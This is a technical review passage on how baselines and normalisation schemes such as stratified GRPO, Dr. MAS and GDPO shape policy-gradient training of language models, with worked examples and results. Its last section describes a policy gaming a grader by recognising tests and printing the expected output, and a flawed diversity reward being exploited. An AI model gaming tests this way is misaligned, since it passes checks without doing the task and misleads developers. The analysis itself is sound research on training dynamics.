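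$$R - \mu_q = (R - \mu_s) + (\mu_s - \mu_q)$$

The second part is the same for every trajectory in the stratum. Zhu and colleagues call it cross-stratum bias, because it favours trajectories from high-reward strata and penalises those from low-reward ones. Removing it lowers the variance of the advantages by exactly the variance between the stratum means.

Their estimator therefore takes a z-score within each stratum. Since a stratum may contain only one or two trajectories, they blend the result with the ordinary GRPO advantage:

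$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{R_i - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{R_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

They tested the method on two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, with $\alpha = 0.6$ for the base model and $\alpha = 0.8$ for the instruction-tuned one. Training used 8 responses per prompt and a reward of 1 for an exact match. Three of the seven benchmarks have questions that usually need one piece of evidence (single-hop), and four have questions that require combining several (multi-hop).

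| Model | Advantage | Single-hop average | Multi-hop average | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GRPO | 50.1 | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| Base | strata only | 48.0 | 28.2 | 36.7 |
| Base | blend | 50.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | GRPO | 41.0 | 20.3 | 29.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | strata only | 48.9 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| Instruction-tuned | blend | 49.9 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

These gains are large, but the biggest, 11.3 points on the instruction-tuned model, is measured against a GRPO run that collapsed during training. On the base model, the whole gain comes from multi-hop questions. About half of it comes from Bamboogle, a benchmark of only 125 questions, where accuracy rose from 12.9% to 42.7%. Searches per question settled at about 2.5 with the blend, compared with about one for the base model under GRPO.

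#### The policy chooses the stratum

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the response. Task buckets meet this condition because the prompt determines the kind of task, but strata based on the number of searches don't, because the policy decides how often to search.

Let $p_s$ be the probability that the policy produces a trajectory in stratum $s$. The average reward on the prompt is $\sum_s p_s\,\mu_s$, and its gradient has two parts:

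$$\nabla_\theta \sum_s p_s\,\mu_s = \underbrace{\sum_s p_s\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu_s}_{\text{do better within each stratum}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \mu_s\,\nabla_\theta\,p_s}_{\text{choose better strata}}$$

Subtracting the stratum means removes the second part, the term for the stratum probabilities, as Zhu and colleagues prove. They derive an expected update of $\sum_s (p_s/\sigma_s)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu_s$ for the stratified z-score. They call the estimator unbiased because it matches this weighted sum of within-stratum gradients, but it is a biased estimate of the gradient of the average reward, which the policy is supposed to maximise.

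For example, suppose that trajectories with a search average a reward of 0.6 on some prompt, those without one average 0.2, and the policy searches 25% of the time. The mean reward is 0.3, and it would be 0.6 if the policy always searched.

| | With a search | Without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trajectories | 25% | 75% |
| Mean reward | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average advantage, prompt mean subtracted | +0.3 | −0.1 |
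| Average advantage, stratum mean subtracted | 0 | 0 |

Let $z$ be the log-odds of searching. Raising $z$ slightly raises the log-probability of a trajectory with a search by 0.75 times that amount, and lowers that of a trajectory without one by 0.25 times that amount. With the prompt mean, the average push on $z$ is

$$0.25 \times 0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.25) = 0.075$$

With the stratum means, it is zero. The policy can get better at using search results and at answering from memory, but on average training doesn't push it to search more often. Dividing by the stratum's spread doesn't change this, since the result is still zero.

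With graded rewards, a better trajectory can even get a lower advantage than a worse one. In the same example, a trajectory that searches and earns 0.4 gets an advantage of −0.2, while one that doesn't search and earns 0.3 gets +0.1, so the update makes the better trajectory less likely and the worse one more likely.

The variance that stratification removes therefore differs from the variance between prompts in a task bucket, which gives no information about which response to a prompt to prefer. The difference between 0.6 and 0.2 is evidence about which strategy to prefer, and "cross-stratum bias" is a misleading name for it.

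*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a general test. A baseline may use information from later in a trajectory if that information is independent of the current action, given the current state. Otherwise the estimate is generally biased and needs a correction. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of whether the day is rainy, which would pass this test for an agent that can't affect the weather. The number of searches fails the test because it depends on the current action.

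#### How far the blend helps

The blend partly restores the missing push towards searching, because its GRPO term still compares trajectories with the prompt mean. The push is $1-\alpha$ times as strong as under GRPO, or 40% for the base model and 20% for the instruction-tuned one. Given enough steps, the policy in the example would still learn to search. But choosing the right strategy matters less than under GRPO, relative to doing well within a strategy, and a penalty for drifting from the reference model would hold the policy closer to its original search rate.

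The blend doesn't always correct the order of the advantages either. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and without the divisions, the searching trajectory that earned 0.4 gets −0.08 and the other one gets +0.06.

Small strata also weaken the reward for discovering a strategy that works. If only one of eight trajectories is right, and it's also the only one with three searches, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. Its stratified advantage is zero because it is alone in its stratum, so the blend gives it +1.06 with $\alpha = 0.6$ and +0.53 with $\alpha = 0.8$.

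The best argument for stratification, which Zhu and colleagues also make, is that it helps exploration. Suppose that trajectories with several searches at first earn an average reward of only 0.15, because the policy hasn't learned to use what it finds, while direct answers average 0.3. GRPO makes repeated searching rarer, possibly before the policy has had enough practice to benefit from it. Stratified advantages let the policy improve at repeated searching without making it rarer. On this view, the method's bias is useful because it delays the choice between strategies.

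This could explain why the policy kept searching repeatedly, but something must also have pushed it to search more. The GRPO term in the blend is the obvious source. The base model's results fit this, since adding that term raised the multi-hop average from 28.2 to 35.3, though it added only 0.3 points on the instruction-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues plot search counts for GRPO and the blend but not for the stratified term alone, so the plots don't show whether that term can raise the counts by itself.

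### By agent role

In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train teams of language-model agents. In their search team, a verifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient, a search agent writes queries, and an answer agent writes the final answer. The whole team gets one reward, so under GRPO every output in a trajectory receives the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it.

Dr. MAS computes the mean $\mu_a$ and spread $\sigma_a$ separately for each agent $a$, over the steps at which that agent acted:

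$$A_{i,a} = \frac{R_i - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

A trajectory therefore counts three times in the search agent's statistics if that agent acted three times in it. Suppose that three of five trajectories succeed after one search each, while the other two fail after three searches each. The mean reward over trajectories is 0.6, but the search agent's own mean is 0.33 because only three of its nine outputs belong to successes. The average advantage of those nine outputs is −0.54 under GRPO and zero under Dr. MAS.

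(The pool can depend on the software as well as on the method. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), on agents that predict what they will observe next, found that its GRPO implementation pooled rewards over steps by default instead of over trajectories.)

Stratified GRPO groups trajectories by their number of searches, which depends on what the model writes. Grouping by agent looks similar, but the agent acting at a given step is chosen before it writes anything, so subtracting that agent's mean doesn't change the expected update, apart from small-sample effects. Training also still encourages searching, because the verifier decides whether to search or stop, and both decisions share the baseline of the verifier's bucket.

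Feng, Zheng and colleagues tested the mean and the spread separately on the search team, giving each agent its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B and sampling 16 attempts per question.

| Mean from | Spread from | Average accuracy (avg@16) | At least one attempt right (pass@16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all trajectories | all trajectories | 28.0 | 40.5 |
| agent | all trajectories | 39.1 | 53.5 |
| all trajectories | agent | 42.9 | 57.6 |
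| agent | agent | 43.8 | 58.3 |

Computing the spread per agent helped more than computing the mean per agent, and doing both worked best. But the run in the first row failed. The team stopped calling the search agent, whose gradient norm rose above 80 and then became undefined. The gain of 15.8 points is therefore mostly the difference between a failed run and a successful one. When all three agents shared one 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO did not fail, and Dr. MAS improved accuracy only from 41.5 to 42.5. An ordinary single agent trained with GRPO scored 42.1.

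The abstract reports a 15.2% gain on search, which matches the relative improvement, not the percentage-point increase, in the average over four settings, including the failed run. In the other three, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Gains on mathematics were more even, at 2.2 to 4.5 points in all four settings.

Their explanation for the breakdown is that the global statistics don't fit each agent, which multiplies the mean squared gradient for agent $a$ by

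$$\frac{\sigma_a^2 + (\mu_a - \mu_q)^2}{\sigma_q^2}$$

They warn that the gradient grows without limit if this factor does. In finite groups, the factor can't exceed $N-1$, because z-scores are limited to $\sqrt{N-1}$. For the groups of five in the search experiment, the maximum is 4, so the mismatch can at most double the root mean square gradient. In the example above, the factor is only 1.22. Something else must have amplified the gradient. One candidate is that the search runs took five updates from each round of sampling, which lets the probability ratios drift away from 1. Another is feedback, in which a damaged policy produces worse samples for the next step.

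### By reward component

Several graders often score the same response, for example one for the answer, one for the format and one for the length. Developers usually add up these rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately before adding. If $r_{c,i}$ is the reward from grader $c$ for response $i$, and $\mu_{q,c}$ and $\sigma_{q,c}$ are the mean and spread of that grader's rewards for the prompt, the method computes

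$$S_i = \sum_c w_c\,\frac{r_{c,i} - \mu_{q,c}}{\sigma_{q,c}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)}$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of grader $c$. Every component sums to zero within its prompt group, so the batch mean is already zero and the second stage only rescales all advantages by a common factor. This keeps them from growing as developers add graders. Without this stage, training occasionally failed to converge. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes another scaling for it, but claims only that the two methods are compatible, not that the combination generally works better.

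The weights have to be applied after dividing by the standard deviation, because a constant factor applied before z-scoring cancels. This can surprise a developer. When *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* varied the coefficient of a prediction reward over a tenfold range, training collapsed in every case, and the size of the normalised advantages showed no trend.

#### Different rewards, same advantage

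Liu, Dong and colleagues motivate GDPO with an example in which a model gives two responses to one prompt, and each response receives two rewards of 0 or 1. The total for each response is then 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages (before the batch stage) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
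| equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(The values are 0.71 rather than 1 because this example uses the standard deviation that divides by one fewer than the number of responses.)

GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better of two responses satisfies one more criterion or two more. GDPO doubles them in the second case, which seems sensible. In the paper's next example, three responses earn 1, 1, 0 from one grader and 0, 0, 1 from the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives three zeros. If the weights are equal, GDPO does too, because the separate z-scores of +0.58, +0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, +1.15 cancel exactly. The paper says that GDPO's advantages would be non-zero, which is wrong in that case.

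*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that GRPO's advantages depend only on the weighted total, so they can't distinguish different trade-offs with the same total. This is a flaw only if the developer wants to maximise something other than the total. Otherwise, two responses with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage. Having more distinct advantage values, which Liu, Dong and colleagues count as a benefit, isn't valuable in itself, since adding random noise would also increase their number.

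The stronger argument is that rewards can differ in scale. GDPO divides each grader's rewards by their own spread, which reweights graders just as a task-level denominator reweights tasks. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) needed this in *Two is better than one*, where they trained a model without reference answers. One reward measures how many sampled answers agree and lies between 0 and 1. The other measures the model's confidence in its tokens, on a scale that depends on its vocabulary size. When they combined the two before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. Normalising them separately fixed this, but the policy still degenerated around step 240 until they added a penalty on a small fraction of tokens.

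Separate normalisation also helps when two rewards conflict, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains. Suppose that correctness and brevity each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is −0.9. Their total has a variance of $0.25 + 0.25 - 0.45 = 0.05$, so GRPO divides by only 0.22 and enlarges small differences in the total. GDPO divides each reward by 0.5 instead. However, GDPO also enlarges small differences when a single reward barely varies within a prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

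#### What GDPO achieved

The tool-calling experiments used a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. The mathematics experiments gave 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Task and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 1.5 billion | accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
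| | correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calls, 3 billion | accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| | correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME mathematics, 1.5 billion | accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME mathematics, 7 billion | accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The tool-calling figures average five training runs per method, which makes them better evidence than most comparisons of normalisation methods. On AIME, neither method beat the untrained model, so GDPO's gains over GRPO mean that it lost less accuracy while shortening responses. GRPO was slightly ahead on some other mathematics benchmarks, for instance by 0.5 points on OlympiadBench with the 7-billion-parameter model.

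Removing the division altogether, as Dr. GRPO does, gave the small tool-calling model 0% correct formats, compared with 76.3% for GRPO. The gap probably comes from prompts where all responses get the same correctness score. On those prompts, GRPO scales a small difference in format up to full size. Without the division, that difference stays small compared with the differences on prompts where correctness varies by several points. The correctness reward swamping the format reward within each prompt can't explain the gap, because GRPO adds the same two rewards in the same proportions.

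Changing the reward sometimes mattered more than changing the normalisation. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.9 points from switching to GDPO. It gained another 4.6 when the length reward went only to correct answers, although the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on response length, because that reward was much easier to earn.

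### Reward components inside task buckets

Graders and kinds of task are separate dimensions, so a developer can normalise along both. The developer chooses the graders and the prompt determines the task, so neither causes the problem that strata do. One way to combine them is to take the mean from the prompt group, a spread $\sigma_{k,c}$ for each grader within task bucket $k$, and then a second spread $\tau_k$ for the weighted sum in that bucket:

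$$A_i = \frac{1}{\tau_k}\sum_c w_c\,\frac{r_{c,i} - \mu_{q,c}}{\sigma_{k,c}}$$

The second division matters if tasks have different numbers of graders. With equal weights, the sum of three uncorrelated z-scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$, so a coding task with three graders would have advantages about 1.7 times as large as those of a mathematics task with one. GDPO's batch stage doesn't correct this, because it divides both tasks' advantages by the same number. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained on one kind of task at a time, so this did not arise in their experiments.

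Taking the first spread from the bucket instead of the prompt group protects graded components from tiny denominators, but it can make 0/1 components more extreme. Suppose that 99% of responses to a coding task have the correct format. The pooled spread of the format reward is then about 0.10. If one response out of sixteen has the wrong format, its format component is −9.4, compared with −3.9 under GDPO. A correctness component with a 50% success rate in the bucket can never exceed 2 in magnitude, so a rare formatting error could outweigh a wrong answer. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum for $\sigma_{k,c}$ or dropping the format reward once the policy has learned the format.

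## How does the choice of baseline change which behaviours get reinforced?

Models trained with different baselines can behave differently, even though a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged, as proved earlier. The proof covers a single update, averaged over responses sampled from the current policy. Training takes many finite steps, each based on a few samples, and every step changes what the policy samples next. Many systems also reuse responses from an older policy, clip the update, or treat positive and negative advantages differently, and in those systems even the average update depends on the baseline.

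### Each step changes the next sample

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) compares baselines that make the update equally noisy. The variance of the gradient is a quadratic function of the baseline, minimised at some value $b^*$, so $b^* + \varepsilon$ and $b^* - \varepsilon$ give the same variance. The paper tests such baselines on a three-armed bandit, in which the policy repeatedly picks one of three options, with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially picks the best option 0.6% of the time and the worst 88% of the time.

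Each baseline was tested in 15 runs. The least noisy baseline, $b^*$, led some runs to the wrong option. With $b^* - 0.5$, the policy quickly settled on a single option, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7 rather than the best one. With $b^* + 0.5$, all 15 runs reached the best option, though possibly more slowly.

The signs of the advantages explain the difference. Under a low baseline, most sampled options have a positive advantage, so each update makes the policy more likely to repeat what it just did. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. Under a high baseline, most advantages are negative, so the policy moves away from what it just did and keeps trying alternatives. In a simpler bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, even the option with a reward of 0 has an advantage of +1. Between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on that option, and larger steps made this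 more likely.

They also prove that, in the three-armed bandit, a policy trained with $b^*$ can settle on the wrong option, while one trained with a noisier baseline between the best and second-best rewards is certain to find the best option. With the noisier baseline, every update favours the best option, whichever option the policy samples.

The pattern also appeared in a small maze of four rooms, with nearby goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 and a distant one worth 1. Policies trained with lower baselines lost entropy faster and tended to get stuck on worse solutions. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more reward but did not fully converge.

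These results don't transfer directly to language models. The theory concerns the natural policy gradient, which in a bandit divides each step by the probability of the sampled option, so a rare choice can move the policy very far. Chung and colleagues prove that the plain policy gradient converges to the right answer in the two-option problem, although their policies could still stay stuck for a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports their main point, finding that the natural gradient's variance is unbounded with or without a baseline, and that using the expected reward as the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive.

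If the pattern does carry over, it matters which rewards are averaged to get the baseline. With one response per prompt and a bucket mean, the baseline is too low for easy prompts and too high for hard ones. The policy would settle early on whatever responses it happens to sample for easy prompts and keep changing its responses to hard ones. A batch mean would have the same effect on whole tasks. In the earlier four-prompt example, no summary had a positive advantage under the batch z-score, so training would tend to make the sampled summaries less likely, whether they were good or bad.

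### Training on old responses

Generating and grading responses can take a long time, so many systems train on responses from an outdated copy of the policy. Call that copy $\mu$. If the algorithm doesn't correct for the difference, subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the expected update by

$$-b\;\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = -b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big]$$

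The average on the right is highest when the policy matches $\mu$, so its gradient is zero there but generally not elsewhere. Lowering the baseline therefore adds a push to imitate the old policy, and raising it adds a push away from the old policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits the update this way, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the imitation term as keeping the policy close to what the data cover.

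The push away from the old policy can continue indefinitely, because a log-probability has no lower bound. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that negative examples can drive the model's logits (the scores that determine token probabilities) towards minus infinity until its output degenerates.

#### How low should the baseline be?

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when training continues on the same old data with a fixed baseline $V$. Let $V^\mu$ be the old policy's average reward. If every response has its own parameter and $V$ is below $V^\mu$, the policy converges to

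$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(o)\,(R(o) - V) - \tau,\ 0\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $V = V^\mu$, all probability goes to the response with the largest $\mu(o)\,(R(o) - V)$. An invented prompt with three possible responses shows how this plays out:

| Baseline | Response worth 0.5 | Response worth 0.8 | Response worth 1 | Mean reward |
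|---|---|---|---|---|
| (old policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 0 | 46.9% | 37.5% | 15.6% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.85 |
| 0.64 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

With a baseline of 0.64, the old policy's exact average reward ($V^\mu$), training settles on the response worth 0.8 because it was three times as common in the data as the best one. The new policy no longer produces the best response, so sampling from it can't bring that response back. A baseline of 0 avoids this but makes training slow. Arnal and colleagues prove that a round of training with a baseline below $V^\mu$ never lowers the mean reward, and that a low enough baseline eventually leads to the best response.

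They then trained three language models, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 3 billion, on competition-style mathematics problems. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and they replaced the model that generated the responses only every 250 steps. The baseline was the prompt mean plus a constant shift. Training accuracy rose as the shift approached zero from below, but the models collapsed when the shift was zero or positive. In a further test of the 8-billion-parameter model, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while seven runs with a shift of −0.1 were more stable.

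Seven runs per setting is unusually good evidence in this field, but 250 steps is a long time to train on responses from the same old version of the model. We can therefore infer little from the result about systems such as *QwenLong-L1.5* that take one update per round. Arnal and colleagues recommend a shift of about −0.1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the recommended shift as 0.01 in a formula where a positive number raises the baseline, so the sign is worth checking when implementing this from another source.

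The lowered baseline had mixed results in a separate comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026). It averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. It scored 9.0 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 and 5.4 points higher on school mathematics, but between 1.1 and 4.5 points lower on the three sets from the AMC and AIME competitions. Imitating an older policy might help least on problems that policy rarely solves, though these competition sets are small and the scores are noisy.

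Adding a constant to the baseline also needs care in a mixture of tasks. Prompts whose responses all earn the same reward no longer drop out of the update. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, lowering the baseline by 0.1 gives each an advantage of +0.1, and the policy learns to imitate them. The same shift would make every advantage positive in a category of summaries whose rewards lie within 0.05 of their prompt means. Applying the shift after dividing by the category's reward spread would at least give it the same relative size in every task.

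#### Why the two results point in opposite directions

Chung and colleagues find that a low baseline destroys variety in a policy's responses, whereas Arnal and colleagues find that a high one does. The results differ because the first policy trains on its own fresh responses and the second on old data. With fresh responses, a low baseline reinforces whatever the policy samples, which makes it more likely to sample the same thing again. Old data don't change with the policy, so this loop can't form. Instead, a low baseline pulls the policy towards a fixed, varied distribution, and the pull stops once the policy reaches it. With a high baseline, old data keep pushing the policy away from a response even after it has moved too far, which fresh samples would reveal.

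### Clipping and one-sided rules

When an algorithm takes several updates from the same responses, clipping limits the change in each token's probability in a direction that depends on the sign of the advantage. With a clip range of 0.2, the limit is a 20% rise if the advantage is positive and a 20% fall if it is negative. If a summary scores above the mean for its prompt but below the batch mean, the first limit applies when the baseline is the prompt mean, and the second applies when it is the batch mean.

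*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related role for clipping. Advantages measured against the prompt's mean reward sum to zero, so positive and negative responses should contribute about equally to the loss. Clipping helps preserve this balance by keeping the policy close to the one that generated the data. If the policy drifts too far, either the positive or the negative responses can dominate the loss, and training becomes unstable.

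Some rules weight successes and failures differently on purpose. *AGPO* (2026) describes one, Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives right answers $+\lambda$ and wrong ones −1. With fresh samples this amounts to an ordinary 0/1 reward with a fixed baseline, since

$$\lambda = (1+\lambda)(1 - b), \qquad -1 = (1+\lambda)(0 - b), \qquad b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0.1$, for instance, is the same as using a baseline of 0.91 on every prompt. The expected direction of the update is the same for every $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ changes the noise and, if the bandit results carry over, how quickly the policy commits to one kind of answer.

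Scaling only the positive advantages after subtracting a mean does change the expected direction of the update. Suppose a rule halves every positive advantage. On a prompt the policy solves 10% of the time, a right answer gets +0.45 and a wrong one −0.10, a gap of 0.55. On a prompt it solves 90% of the time, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.90, a gap of 0.95. The average update depends on this gap, so hard prompts lose influence relative to easy ones. If both prompts used a shared baseline of 0.5, the gap would be 0.75 for each. Under a rule like this, choosing between a prompt mean and a bucket mean also changes what the policy learns on average.

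### Rare successes

Suppose that one of 16 responses to a hard prompt is right, in a bucket where half of all responses are right.

| Formula | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Gap | Sum over 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +3.87 | −0.26 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Prompt mean, bucket spread | +1.88 | −0.13 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Bucket z-score | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −14 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.94 | −0.06 | 1.00 | 0 |

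The two formulas that divide by the bucket's spread have the same gap between success and failure, so they give the same average update, but their updates differ in this step. With the prompt mean, the one success gets as much weight as all 15 failures together. The bucket z-score gives each failure as much weight as the success, so the update mainly lowers the probability of the 15 failures and moves it to responses the policy didn't sample. That may help the policy explore, but the new responses aren't necessarily better.

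Under GRPO, the advantage of the only successful response in a group of size $G$ is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.9 for 16 responses and 7.9 for 64. But the loss averages over the group, so that response's contribution falls from $3.9/16 = 0.24$ to $7.9/64 = 0.12$.

Every token in the successful response gets the same advantage. If the policy guessed the answer after a page of bad reasoning, the update reinforces that reasoning as strongly as it would a correct derivation. A grader that checks only the final answer rewards both equally, and when a single response has a large advantage, one lucky guess has a large effect on the update.

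GRPO gives the same extra weight to prompts with very low and very high success rates. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that weighting these two cases differently can help, especially when training starts from scratch. Its theory also suggests sampling more responses when the success rate is close to zero, although the experiments don't test this.

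### Confidence

The choice of denominator can make a model overconfident, as in the earlier forecasting example. Bereket and Leskovec measured this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained a minimal model to forecast the answers to 10,000 synthetic yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes". They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. In both cases, the reward was the log-probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

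The calibration error below is the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, so 0 is perfect.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

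On the synthetic data, GRPO's forecasts went to the lowest available number when the true probability was below 50% and to the highest when it was above. Accuracy stayed the same because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast is on, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem.

Once forecasts become overconfident, GRPO keeps pushing them in the same direction. Suppose that an event occurs 70% of the time and the policy's forecasts cluster around 95%. Raising a forecast by one point gains about 0.01 when the event occurs and loses about 0.2 when it doesn't, so on average the change is

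$$0.7 \times 0.01 - 0.3 \times 0.2 \approx -0.05$$

and the forecasts should come down. But the spread of rewards within the group is also about 19 times as large when the event doesn't occur. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equally large, as in the earlier example, so GRPO still raises the forecasts.

Clipping doesn't explain the error, because results on the synthetic data were nearly identical with one update per round and with ten, and with a loose clip range and a very tight one. However, the 0.292 error on the gene task was measured late in GRPO training, after validation reward had begun to fall. Bereket and Leskovec chose that checkpoint to see where GRPO converges, and an earlier one would probably have given a smaller error.

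### Noise in the grader

As explained earlier, dividing by each prompt's spread enlarges a grader's random errors when the responses hardly differ in quality. In the model that Li and colleagues use, errors with variance $\tau^2$ account for this share of the advantage's variance:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \tau^2}$$

Suppose the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 0.20 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. Noise then makes up 20% of the reward variance on the first prompt and 80% on the second. GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by that prompt's own standard deviation, so advantages on both prompts have a standard deviation of 1. Without that division, the typical advantage would be 0.22 on the first prompt and 0.11 on the second. Dividing by a standard deviation shared across the task category would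 preserve this two-to-one ratio.

The ablation that showed gains for ordinary GRPO also tests two rewards that combine quality and variety. The first multiplies the quality score by the share of the response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response to the prompt. The second uses a classifier to count how many of the other responses differ in meaning from the one being scored.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with division → without | Distinct answers, with division → without |
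|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5 → 53.8 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

All three rewards gave better results without the division. The number of distinct answers rose most with the last one, the reward for variety, so the choice of denominator affected how well that reward worked. On ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts, it scored 0.9 points lower without the division, but this difference is within the error range.

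### Length and entropy

The denominator can also affect response length. In the *QwenLong-L1.5* training curves described earlier, balanced sampling alone steadied the entropy, but controlling response length also required dividing by the task's spread. Training used one update per round of sampling and no drift penalty, so neither clipping nor a drift penalty can explain these differences. The baseline can't explain them either, because all versions subtracted the prompt mean.

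The report attributes this to the larger denominator and the separate spread for each task, but its other experiments suggest a more specific mechanism. In wrong responses, the tokens the model was most uncertain about also had the largest gradients, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Right and wrong responses share much more text on long-document questions than on competition mathematics, with overlap scores of 45 and 28 respectively. Making a wrong response less likely therefore also makes many correct steps less likely.

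GRPO can penalise wrong responses very strongly. When seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65. Dividing by a task-wide standard deviation of 0.5 instead would give it −1.75. Smaller negative advantages on uncertain tokens might well keep entropy lower, though no run isolates this effect.

The team also tried ignoring the negative advantages of high-entropy responses, which raised the average benchmark score from 56.1 to 57.4. An adaptive version reached 59.4. It drops all responses with negative advantages when the batch's entropy exceeds an upper limit and brings them back when entropy falls below a lower limit. The baseline matters more under a rule like this, because the sign of the advantage determines which responses the update uses. If the baseline is the batch mean, a task with generally low scores could lose nearly all of its responses whenever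 entropy is high.

### When the policy learns to exploit one bucket's grader

In the mathematics experiments of Li and colleagues, the policy exploited a flaw in the reward for new word sequences, often by writing in another language or adding comments about how hard the problem was. Average accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO. The experiments don't compare baselines, so the example below relies on calculation.

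Suppose a quarter of each batch is programming problems that are too hard for the policy, so honest attempts always score 0. The policy then starts to score 1 on some responses by recognising the tests and printing the expected output. Every prompt has 16 responses, and the exploit spreads equally fast on all the programming problems. In the rest of the batch, half of the responses score 1 and half score 0.

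| Responses that exploit the grader | Mean raw reward in the bucket | GRPO, exploit | GRPO, honest attempt | Batch z-score, exploit | Batch z-score, honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1.25 | −0.80 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.80 | −1.25 |
| 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 0 | (none left) | +0.77 | (none left) |

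Under GRPO, the exploit gets its largest advantage when it first appears. When only one honest attempt is left, its advantage is −3.87. Once every response exploits the grader, all advantages are zero and the bucket looks finished. Z-scoring rewards over the bucket would give the same advantages here, because all its prompts are at the same stage.

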